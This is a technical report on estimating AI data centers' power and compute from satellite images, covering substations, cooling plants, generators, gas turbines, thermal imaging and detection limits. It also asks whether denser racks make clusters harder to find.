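A site of around 10 MW may have no high-voltage substation of its own. The same utility requires a load of at least 30 MW within ten years for a direct connection to a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. Smaller customers usually take power at a lower voltage from a substation that also serves their neighbors. xAI's Colossus 1 draws 8 MW this way from an existing substation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such a load needs only modest transformers. In a worked example from the US Army Corps of Engineers, a load of 15 MVA starts with two 7.5 MVA transformers. As the load grows by 3% a year, fans are added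 in the eleventh year and a third transformer in the twentieth.

The Chandler substation will have about 100 MW of load, at least for a while. Its summer load is projected to be 32 MW when it opens and 112 MW in 2029, but the utility planned its 1.9-hectare yard for about 270 MW. An estimate based on the finished yard would be about eight times the projected load in the first summer. Data center customers typically request the most power their buildings could ever use, so a substation is better evidence of the owner's plans than of the current load.

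The largest published substation area is at Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where the local utility, Entergy (2025), says its Smalling Substation will cover about 55 acres (22 hectares). BIZ Magazine reports that Meta will also build six substations. The site's load is uncertain, but state regulators approved 2,262 MW of new gas plants for it, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). If the load is close to that figure, Smalling alone will take up about one hectare per 100 MW, and Meta's six substations will add to that.

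Owners have little financial reason to make these substation yards smaller. The four in Virginia should cost between $10 million and $12 million each. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center usually costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the substations cost little more than 0.1% as much as the data centers they serve.

### Voltage, redundancy and insulation

Smalling is larger partly because it connects to the grid at 500 kV rather than 230 kV. In an open-air substation, air gaps insulate the bare conductors from each other, and higher voltages require wider gaps. The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell warns that open-air substations above 230 kV can need a lot of land.

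Backup connections take up space too. In the simplest layout, all circuits connect to one metal bar, called a busbar, so a fault on it cuts them all off. National Grid's *Substation configuration and build types* explains that a second busbar lets operators move the load during faults and repairs, but takes up more space and costs more. For loads above 100 MW, the Virginia utility requires a ring, in which the breakers are connected in a loop so that a crew can work on one without interrupting the supply.

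Gas-insulated substations are much more compact than open-air ones because their conductors are enclosed in metal pipes filled with a gas that insulates far better than air, traditionally sulfur hexafluoride. The manufacturer ABB says they sometimes take up only a third of the area. The equipment costs more and usually goes inside a building.

Two sites with the same power could therefore have substations that differ threefold in area, a difference nearly as large as the fourfold difference in power between the DGX H100 and Vera Rubin builds. According to Epoch AI, substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings, although cables still come out of them. The Federation of American Scientists found the same in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where a building helps control the temperature. A building can also muffle transformer hum.

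Power lines can take up more land than the substations. The lines for the four Virginia substations need about 34 hectares of new corridor, 4.5 times the area of the substations. But counting lines is a poor way to estimate power. Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina, uses rough capacities of 750 MW for a 230 kV line and 2,100 MW for a 500 kV line. Each of the new 230 kV circuits in Virginia can carry 1,573 MVA, about twice the council's figure, because it has two conductors per phase. One circuit could supply all four substations, but the utility is building several so that no single failure blacks them out.

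### 800-volt direct current

Most data centers distribute power to their racks as alternating current at 415 or 480 volts. NVIDIA wants to replace this with 800-volt direct current for its Kyber racks.

NVIDIA claims that the same copper can carry over 150% more power at 800 volts, but a simple comparison gives a gain of 67%. Per ampere, each wire carries 400 watts in a two-wire, 800-volt system and 240 watts in a three-wire, 415-volt system. NVIDIA may be comparing complete systems, including neutral and ground wires, or using a different baseline.

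A solid-state transformer would go further, replacing both an ordinary transformer and the equipment that converts alternating to direct current. An ordinary transformer works at the grid's 50 or 60 cycles a second and needs a heavy iron core. A solid-state transformer uses electronic switches to raise the frequency to thousands of cycles a second, so a much smaller core can transfer the same power, and then converts the output to direct current. One cabinet could take power at the site's medium voltage, such as 34.5 kV, and deliver 800 volts of direct current.

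These changes would shrink the electrical rooms, which are part of the support space, and could affect the building's size more than denser racks do. In the Vera Rubin build, support space and spare room take up about 16,000 of the building's 18,000 square meters. Cutting that area by 10% would save 1,600 square meters, nearly as much as eliminating the equipment hall.

Direct current would hardly change the grid connection, because the racks would still need the same power. If it saved 5% of total power by avoiding conversion losses, a 136 MW site would still need 129 MW. Large transformers would still have to step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV. Siemens' Vera Rubin design starts at a 34.5 kV connection, so at a site like that, these transformers may stand in the utility's yard, outside the data center's fence.

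As of late 2026, the 800-volt system is mostly still to come, because Kyber is reportedly delayed to 2028. In October 2025, NVIDIA said that Foxconn was building a 40 MW data center in Taiwan for 800 volts and that CoreWeave, Oracle and others were designing for it. Solid-state transformers seem to be at an earlier stage, and firm reports of one powering a large AI cluster are hard to find.

### Backup generators and batteries

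Backup generators are usually diesel engines in long, pale enclosures, which stand in rows beside the building. They have exhaust stacks but no rows of fans on top, which helps distinguish them from chillers.

Published generator counts per 100 MW are rare, but one can be estimated. A large diesel generator supplies about 2.5 MW, so 40 can carry 100 MW. With the same redundancy as Schneider Electric's Reference Design 100, in which two of every three power systems can carry the load, the number rises to 60. If each enclosure measures 13 by 3.5 meters and the gaps between them take up an equal area, the generators need between 3,600 and 5,500 square meters per 100 MW of site power, about the same area as the cooling plant.

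The table gives the same estimate for all three builds. The lower substation figure is scaled from the Virginia average of 0.69 hectares per 100 MW, and the upper figure is the area of one full-size Virginia yard.

| Build | Open-air substation | Backup generators | Generator area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.2–2.0 ha | 70–120 | 6,300–11,000 m² |
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.7–2.0 ha | 40–70 | 3,600–6,300 m² |
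| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 0.3–2.0 ha | 17–35 | 1,500–3,200 m² |

A full-size substation yard of two hectares would be larger than the entire building in the Vera Rubin build, using the middle of the building's estimated size range. A utility might well build a yard that size if it expected the site to grow.

The generator counts apply only if the owner backs up the full load. According to Epoch AI, this used to be the usual practice, but backup capacity at the largest AI data centers is increasingly well below peak power. A training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, so a developer may prefer losing a few hours to buying dozens of generators that rarely run. Air quality permits usually list the number and size of the generators, but for a large AI site their total capacity is now better treated as a minimum for the site's power.

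Outdoor batteries are becoming more common. Siemens' design includes battery storage that carries the site through brief grid disturbances and smooths the rapid power swings that AI workloads cause. Power Magazine describes storage of more than 100 megawatt-hours at a very large campus, enough to run a 136 MW site for about 44 minutes. If a six-meter container holds 5 megawatt-hours, 100 megawatt-hours would fill 20 containers, which would cover about 300 square meters, excluding the gaps between them. Some storage is out of sight inside the racks, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 20 times as much as its predecessor.

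### Gas turbines

Some owners generate their own power because the grid can't supply enough in time. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks and big square air filters. Installing them can add what amounts to a small power station to a site without changing its compute.

Colossus 1 is the best-documented case. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The number of turbines fell by two thirds in six months while the data center stayed in operation, so an estimate of its compute based on turbines would have wrongly fallen too.

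The site's substations, by contrast, can lead an observer to underestimate its IT power. The local utility said that one new substation would have a capacity of 150 MW. A second looked about the same size in satellite images, so the Federation inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. The total grid supply of about 300 MW would support roughly 215 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, but Epoch AI currently estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW. Unless the grid supply has grown since 2025, on-site generation must cover the difference, which is more than a third of the IT power.

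Abilene also has gas turbines in a corner of the campus. Epoch AI calculates that the campus's eight data center buildings take up 10% of its area, or about 36 of 360 hectares. At the Virginia average, substations for eight buildings of 147 MW each would cover about 8 hectares, or 2% of the campus.

Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants of 754 MW each for Meta's site in August 2025. A March 2026 agreement added seven more, along with up to 2,500 MW of solar power and about 240 miles of transmission lines, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). Meta is paying for all of this, but the plants will feed the state's grid and don't have to be next to the data center. When Epoch AI measures a campus, it excludes more distant power plants, even if they connect to the substation next door.

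## What satellite images show of a data center, and down to what size

An observer who knows where a data center is can use satellite images to measure its cooling plant, substation and generators, and this works fairly well for large sites. There is much less evidence that anyone can find an unknown site from images alone, which requires picking it out from millions of other buildings.

### What shows at each resolution

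The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels. New images arrive often, so Epoch AI uses them to see when an owner clears land and when the shells and roofs of the buildings go up. The images are far too coarse to show equipment.

Epoch AI recommends images with pixels of 30 cm or less for identifying cooling equipment, and gets them from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. The 5.5-meter fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha are 18 pixels across at 30 cm, so they are easy to count. A chiller fan a little under a meter across covers three pixels at 30 cm and fewer than two at 50 cm, where neighboring fans blur together. The Federation of American Scientists says these smaller fans generally become distinct only in images finer than 30 cm. A 50 cm image can therefore show that a site has a cooling plant, but not in enough detail to estimate its capacity.

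| Pixel width | Example | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Landsat thermal images | Broad differences in surface temperature |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | Cleared land, roads, building shells, finished roofs |
| 3.5 m | HotSat-2 thermal images | Warm and cold groups of equipment |
| 50 cm | Commercial images | Substations, rows of generators, large cooling towers |
| 30 cm or less | Commercial images | Individual chillers and the fans on them |

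High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation. Abilene's campus covers 3.6 square kilometers, so even at high prices an image of it costs little compared with the data center. Imaging the contiguous United States once, about 7.7 million square kilometers of land, would cost around $115 million at the lowest price. The images would also contain about 1,100 times as many pixels as Sentinel-2 images of the same area.

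### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment with a simple formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the unit's type, number of fans, fan diameter and footprint, all of which an analyst can determine from above. Cooling towers have a separate model. The cooling overhead is a number slightly above one that accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

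Suppose an image shows 60 chillers with 24 fans each. If each chiller can remove 2 MW of heat and the cooling overhead is 1.2, the site has 100 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it needs 140 MW in total. But the 24-fan chiller in Trane's catalog removes 1.4 to 2.1 MW, so the same image could mean 70 to 105 MW of IT power.

Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This test somewhat favors the model, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. Most of the reference figures are also estimates. Epoch AI had a true cooling capacity for only two sites. The model matched both almost perfectly, but one of them is presumably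 Omaha, where the match may be a coincidence.

A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this implies an 80% chance that the real value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

Epoch AI's six power estimates for Stargate Abilene draw on more than satellite images. Some come from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, a factor of about 1.4. Since only some of the six depend on images, their agreement reflects how well documented this American site is more than what an observer could learn from satellite images alone.

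The range was wider at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to apply two models and add the results.

### When the type of cooling is wrong or hidden

The factor of 1.4 applies when the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch AI mistook the fans at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, about four times its present estimate. The fans were large and clearly visible, so a sharper image might not have helped. A smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

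The cooling model is the usual way to measure a site, but it doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. An experienced analyst can still recognize these buildings easily. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings that looked like an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

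### Identical buildings in Inner Mongolia

Cooling equipment can also distinguish buildings that otherwise look alike. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in northern China, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that the buildings in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers than those in the other two. They conclude that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, so they exclude it and estimate 286 MW of IT power from the cooling units on the four finished buildings in the other zones.

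The cooling plant could support 286 MW if the racks were full. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, gives 216 MW for the same four buildings once all are running. The lower figure seems to be based on a report that about 76% of racks in the Horinger area are occupied, since 76% of 286 is 217. Someone with only the images would have had no reason to make that correction.

Compute is much less certain than power. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings now running at Horinger provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. To get from power to compute, they had to use Huawei's chip sales and assume that each chip goes into service four months after its sale. The three buildings have 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* lists a site with only 133 MW that provides 151,000 H100-equivalents because Meta can buy more efficient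 chips.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power consumption. The Federation accepts that the images do not show chips but argues that they are still useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation on power, but Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for compute wherever the chips are unknown.

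### Checking announcements at Ajman and Memphis

In its two case studies, the Federation uses images mainly to check what companies say. The first covers a data center that Khazna, a large Middle Eastern developer, is building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. If the total of 100 MW is IT power and the area is floor area, the density is 1 kW per square meter, less than half that of an Abilene building.

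Khazna said on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing a perimeter and a dark line across the site. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

Satellite images gave less support to the next announcement. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows large areas of bare ground without foundations, and the Federation judges that the builders could not have finished the steel in the following 18 days. It thinks the steel was only nearing completion in August, but acknowledges that Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures." Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but its April update gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

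Ajman suits this method because construction changes a large area over many months, so an observer can use old or low-resolution images. The Federation suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks the owner plans. It doesn't count the rows at Ajman, and doing so would need a high-resolution image from the right weeks of construction.

The second case is Colossus 1, where the Federation labels the parts of a working site. It identifies the main building by its central position, flat white roof and size, but says the building might not be recognizable on its own. The equipment around it makes the identification clear: three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling units. A marked-up image published by the local utility confirmed the labels for two of the substations.

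A warehouse can have the same roof as a data center. The Federation advises looking at the edges, where a warehouse has trucks and loading bays and a data center has cooling and electrical equipment. But its analyst already knew what stood at both sites, so neither case tests whether someone could have found them.

### Signs that a site is running

A finished building with a full cooling plant may still be empty or waiting for power, but ordinary satellite images offer a few clues about whether it is running. Many satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments. The blades of a turning fan move between those moments, so they appear as colored smears in the combined image. Epoch AI treats these smears as evidence that the fans are on.

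Epoch AI used satellite images to date the start of operations at three Horinger buildings, and also looked for water vapor above the cooling towers. In March 2026, one building had its towers installed, but Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational because there was no vapor and a crane still stood over the roof. By May 12, the fans showed colored smears and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI added the building's 45 MW to the total. It used the same two signs for two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain site. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI relied on the smears alone to count a building as operational at a site with 82 MW of IT power.

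A turning fan shows that the cooling is on, although an owner could be testing it. A still fan or a lack of visible vapor is much weaker evidence that the cooling is off, because a plant with spare units doesn't need all of them on a cold day, and vapor is often invisible in warm, dry weather. None of these clues shows how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI says that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

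### Thermal images

Free thermal satellite images are too coarse for most data centers, even though the machines inside release tens of megawatts of heat. Thermal cameras record the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. *HeatMat* (2026), a project that simulates heat in cities, reports that Landsat's thermal images have 100-meter pixels, are taken every 16 days and are accurate to about 3°C.

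By a rough calculation, the air-cooled chillers at a site with 10 MW of IT power would cover about 400 to 600 square meters, including the gaps between them, or 4 to 6% of one Landsat thermal pixel. If their surfaces were 10°C warmer than the surroundings, the pixel would be only about half a degree warmer. An observer can detect differences between neighboring pixels that are smaller than the 3°C accuracy, but sunlit roofs and parking lots easily differ by several degrees. The chillers at a 100 MW site would warm a pixel by 4 to 6°C if they all fell within it, and might stand out at night. Cooling towers would be harder to detect, since much of their heat leaves as water vapor.

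The British company SatVu sells much finer thermal images. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, had a resolution of up to 3.5 meters by day and night and operated from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. Its second, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that customers have been able to order images since June 29, also at 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a cooling tower cell ten meters square covers about three by three pixels, and a 16-meter chiller is four or five pixels long but less than one wide. An observer might be able to tell a warm row of machines from a cold one, but could not count fans.

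In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), marketing aimed at investors, SatVu says it can detect a data center going live, often days or weeks before any public announcement, and show which substation units are under load. It also promises continuous monitoring regardless of weather, which is hard to accept because clouds block thermal infrared light and a satellite in low orbit passes over any one site only briefly.

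SatVu's main example is a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, which it released in December 2025 and described as revealing near-real-time activity (SatVu, 2025). HotSat-1 had stopped working two years earlier and HotSat-2 had not yet launched, so if the image came from one of SatVu's own satellites, it was about two years old. The image may well show warm equipment at a large site already known to be running, but it does not show how small a site the method could detect.

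Thermal cameras on drones have produced more convincing cases, though these too come from a company that sells the flights. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a flight over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, on March 9, 2026. An industry database listed the site's first 50 MW building as operational since October 2025. The building looked finished and cooling units covered its roof, but all of them were cold, so SynMax concluded that it was not yet running. Someone counting the cooling units in an ordinary satellite image would have counted the full 50 MW as running.

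The opposite happened in Oklahoma. The same database listed an expected start date of July 31, 2026 for a 100 MW hall in Muskogee, and SynMax's own satellite monitoring had shown only incremental change. *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (SynMax, 2026) reports that the hall was already running when observed by drone on July 15.

A drone flies close enough to see individual units, so its results do not apply to a satellite with 3.5-meter pixels. It also needs access to the airspace, which a government trying to conceal something could refuse. Neither SatVu nor SynMax gives a tested figure for the smallest data center a thermal camera can detect. The Federation expects HotSat-2 to show useful signatures but lists the whole subject as future research.

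### Searching among millions of buildings

OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, contains more than 64 million buildings in the United States. To find data centers among them, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started with addresses from commercial records and matched each one to a building outline on the map. The researchers then checked the images by eye for large uniform buildings, groups of similarly sized buildings, and visible electrical equipment. They warn that an address record may be out of date or point to the wrong building on a campus, and that the newest sites may not appear in the images yet.

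Epoch AI also usually starts with text, learning of sites from company announcements, news, databases and social media. It turns to satellite images when it knows a site's city or county but not its address. Searching an area that size often works. It can also reveal sites Epoch AI did not know about, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio.

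Searching a whole country is a much larger job. Development Seed, a mapping company, searched whole countries for high-voltage towers for the World Bank. The towers were recognizable only at about 50 cm per pixel, and the company had to handle tens of millions of image tiles for each country. Downloading the tiles was itself a serious computing task.

An observer could reduce the work by looking for newly cleared land in free Sentinel-2 images and buying high-resolution images only of those places. This would catch most large new campuses, but it would also pick up every new warehouse and factory. It would miss a site like Colossus 1, which xAI put in an existing factory.

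The Federation says that finding even very large data centers without already knowing their locations may not be feasible, because the buildings can be too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual.

### Clymer's classifier

*Data Center Classifier* (2025), by the researcher Joshua Clymer, is a program that uses images to predict whether a site is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

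This result is the main empirical support for the claim that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW. The largest data center missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that size and 10 MW. The program's actual detection limit could therefore lie anywhere in that range, or vary with the type of cooling.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, and a perfect score means little without it. If a program finds all of n sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for 30 sites and 1% for 300.

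Their account also omits the type of image and how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. Whether the program could search a whole country depends on its rate of false alarms. If it were wrong about one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of 64 million buildings would flag 64,000 by mistake. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even if there were 1,325 and all of them were in the United States, the false alarms would outnumber them by almost 50 to one.

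Ignoring small buildings would remove most of the false alarms. Analysts would need to check the rest against higher-resolution images, permits or electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter. Used that way, the classifier may not conflict with the Federation's doubts, because recognizing a data center in an image of the right place is only the last step in finding one.

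It is also harder to tell whether a data center runs AI than to recognize it as a data center. Most data centers above 10 MW probably did other work when Pilz and Heim made their estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Like AI data centers, these mines draw steady power and release it as heat.

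### Clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the 10 MW figure by considering what cooling a cluster needs at three sizes and how many ordinary buildings have the same equipment. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and take their building statistics from a 2018 US government survey.

| Cluster | Power | Typical cooling | Same equipment on US commercial buildings |
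|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor area |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor area |

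The largest of the three clusters fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are normally found on buildings at least nine times that size, so a row of them beside this one is unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same box-shaped chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The smallest cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioners.

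The argument for the largest cluster is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3% is well over 100,000 buildings with a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten reply in effect that a 10 MW cluster needs tall arrays on the ground, while other buildings tend to have small packages on the roof. An observer then has to judge the size of the towers as well as notice them. Some AI sites also have no towers, such as Abilene, which uses air-cooled chillers for far more than 10 MW.

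The amount of cooling relative to the size of the building may be a better clue than the type of cooling. An ordinary office needs very roughly 0.1 kW of cooling per square meter of floor. A 10 MW cluster with 12 MW of cooling in a 2,000-square-meter building has 6 kW per square meter, about 60 times as much, which is unusual whichever cooling equipment the owner has chosen. But the 1.2 MW of cooling for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is about what a 12,000-square-meter office building or hospital would need, and a country has thousands of those.

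Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* gives some idea of how small a known site can be and still be measurable. It covers a site with an estimated 16 MW of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of a fourth building whose shell was still under construction. They already knew where to look, so this example is little evidence of whether they could find an unknown site of that size.

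Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on a single analysis, that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is, they think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They say they have under-investigated deliberate hiding, and they do not test it.

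Electricity records could help identify larger sites because they are independent of images. They might show that a building that looks ordinary from above draws far more power than expected, or that a suspected data center draws far less. But a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill or a large hospital campus, and a foreign observer would need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

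### How much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI's database is the best public record of what observers have found. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. On December 3, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

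Satellites may still be able to see the compute missing from Epoch AI's database, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The database has since grown to 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, an average of about 160 MW each. Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Coverage tripled in about a year, largely because Epoch AI studied more sites, so the coverage figure depends on research effort at least as much as on what satellites can see.

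How much analysts can learn about a data center from satellite images also depends on how much companies and governments publish. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Analysts can measure a Chinese site from satellite images, as at Horinger, but Epoch AI still relied on Huawei's documents and a local government notice to work out what the buildings there were for and when one of them was finished.

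Chip sales give a separate check on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, but this limit is very loose, since a million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

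## Does higher rack density make a cluster harder to see?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Denser racks need a smaller equipment hall for the same compute.
2. A smaller hall means a smaller building.
3. The cooling plant and substation shrink too.
4. Smaller sites are harder to recognize in satellite images.

Denser racks usually shrink the data hall, but this makes the building only slightly smaller. The cooling plant and substation shrink as chips become more efficient, and rack density has very little effect on their size. Smaller sites are harder to recognize, but this matters mainly for sites below a few tens of megawatts.

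### The hall and the building

Schneider Electric's Reference Design 109, *7,392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)*, gives floor areas for a facility with 48 GB200 racks of 132 kW each and 48 network racks of 22 kW each. The table compares it with Reference Design 100, which has racks of up to 73 kW but still includes a hall of mostly ordinary racks.

| | Reference Design 100 | Reference Design 109 |
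|---|---|---|
| IT power | 3.8 MW | 7.4 MW |
| Hall area | 574 m² | 510 m² |
| Overall space | 3,060 m² | 3,510 m² |
| Hall area per MW of IT power | 150 m² | 69 m² |
| Other area per MW of IT power | 650 m² | 406 m² |
| Cooling capacity per MW of IT power | 1.30–1.43 MW | 1.22–1.27 MW |
| Peak facility power per MW of IT power | 1.64–1.70 MW | 1.42 MW |

The GB200 hall is 11% smaller than the two older halls together, although it has nearly twice the power. The facility around it is 15% larger. Per megawatt, the whole facility shrinks from about 800 to 475 square meters, but the hall accounts for only a quarter of that reduction.

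The rest comes from support space, and rack density doesn't directly explain it. Reference Design 109 has four 3 MW power systems, any three of which can carry the load, so a quarter of the capacity is spare instead of a third. It also sends most of its heat to adiabatic coolers, which use much less electricity than chillers and so need less electrical equipment. Those coolers work because the racks accept liquid at 40°C, so liquid cooling explains some of the difference. Some may also come from how much of the yard Schneider Electric counts as "overall space".

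A 7.5 MW GB300 facility would cover about 5,400 square meters if it had as much space outside the hall per megawatt as Reference Design 100. At the newer design's overall ratio of 475 square meters per megawatt, it would cover about 3,600. The hall takes up only 15% of this more compact building, so doubling the hall's density again would reduce the building's area by 7%.

The first premise also has exceptions, because the power per rack can rise without a gain in compute. According to Lockwood, a Vera Rubin rack performs 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second and has 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. If that ratio applies to 8-bit work, a GB300 rack is no faster than a GB200 rack at such work. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then fill 550 racks of either generation, but would draw up to 89 MW with GB300 instead of 83 MW with GB200. The hall would be the same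 size, but the cooling plant would need to be slightly larger.

Changing the racks' power setting can have the same effect. Vera Rubin racks have a lower setting of about 190 kW and a higher one of about 230 kW, according to the bitcoin-mining publication Hashrate Index. An operator who switches 157 racks from the lower setting to the higher one raises their power density by a fifth without moving anything. The site then needs about 8 MW more cooling capacity, or roughly three more large chillers.

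### The cooling plant and the substation

For the same IT power, Reference Design 109 has 6 to 11% less cooling capacity and 13 to 17% lower peak power than Reference Design 100. These reductions are small and come from warmer water and less spare equipment. An owner who spread the same chips over more racks, with liquid at the same temperature, would still get most of the reductions.

The next table collects the estimates for the running example, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers and an outdoor substation.

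| Build | Compute racks | IT power | Hall | Building | Cooling plant | Substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 3,125 | 145 MW | 16,000–25,000 m² | 53,000–112,000 m² | 5,900–9,000 m² | 12,000–20,000 m² |
| GB200 NVL72 | 550 | 83 MW | 4,500–6,700 m² | 25,000–56,000 m² | 3,400–5,200 m² | 7,000–20,000 m² |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 157 | 34–41 MW | 1,500–2,600 m² | 10,000–27,000 m² | 1,400–2,600 m² | 3,000–20,000 m² |
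| Reduction, first to last | 20 times | 4 times | 10 times | 4.5 times | 4 times | 1 to 4 times |

The biggest reductions are in the racks and the hall, which the roof hides. The substation may not shrink if the utility builds a standard yard.

### Density and efficiency separated

Comparing real hardware generations mixes the effects of density and efficiency, so the table below changes one at a time. It uses the middle of each estimated range, with 425 square meters per megawatt for support space and spare room. It also assumes that the substation scales with load and that the site's total power is 1.3 times its IT power, a ratio that is typical according to Epoch AI.

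| Case | IT power | Hall | Building | Cooling plant | Substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 efficiency, H100 density | 145 MW | 20,500 m² | 82,000 m² | 7,500 m² | 13,000 m² |
| H100 efficiency, Vera Rubin density | 145 MW | 7,900 m² | 69,500 m² | 7,500 m² | 13,000 m² |
| Vera Rubin efficiency, H100 density | 37.5 MW | 5,300 m² | 21,200 m² | 1,900 m² | 3,400 m² |
| Vera Rubin efficiency, Vera Rubin density | 37.5 MW | 2,000 m² | 18,000 m² | 1,900 m² | 3,400 m² |

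If rack density rises and compute per watt stays fixed, the hall shrinks by about 60% and the building by 15%. The cooling plant and substation stay the same size, so the combined area of the building, cooling plant and substation falls by 12%. If compute per watt rises and density stays fixed, the hall, building, cooling plant and substation each shrink by about 74%.

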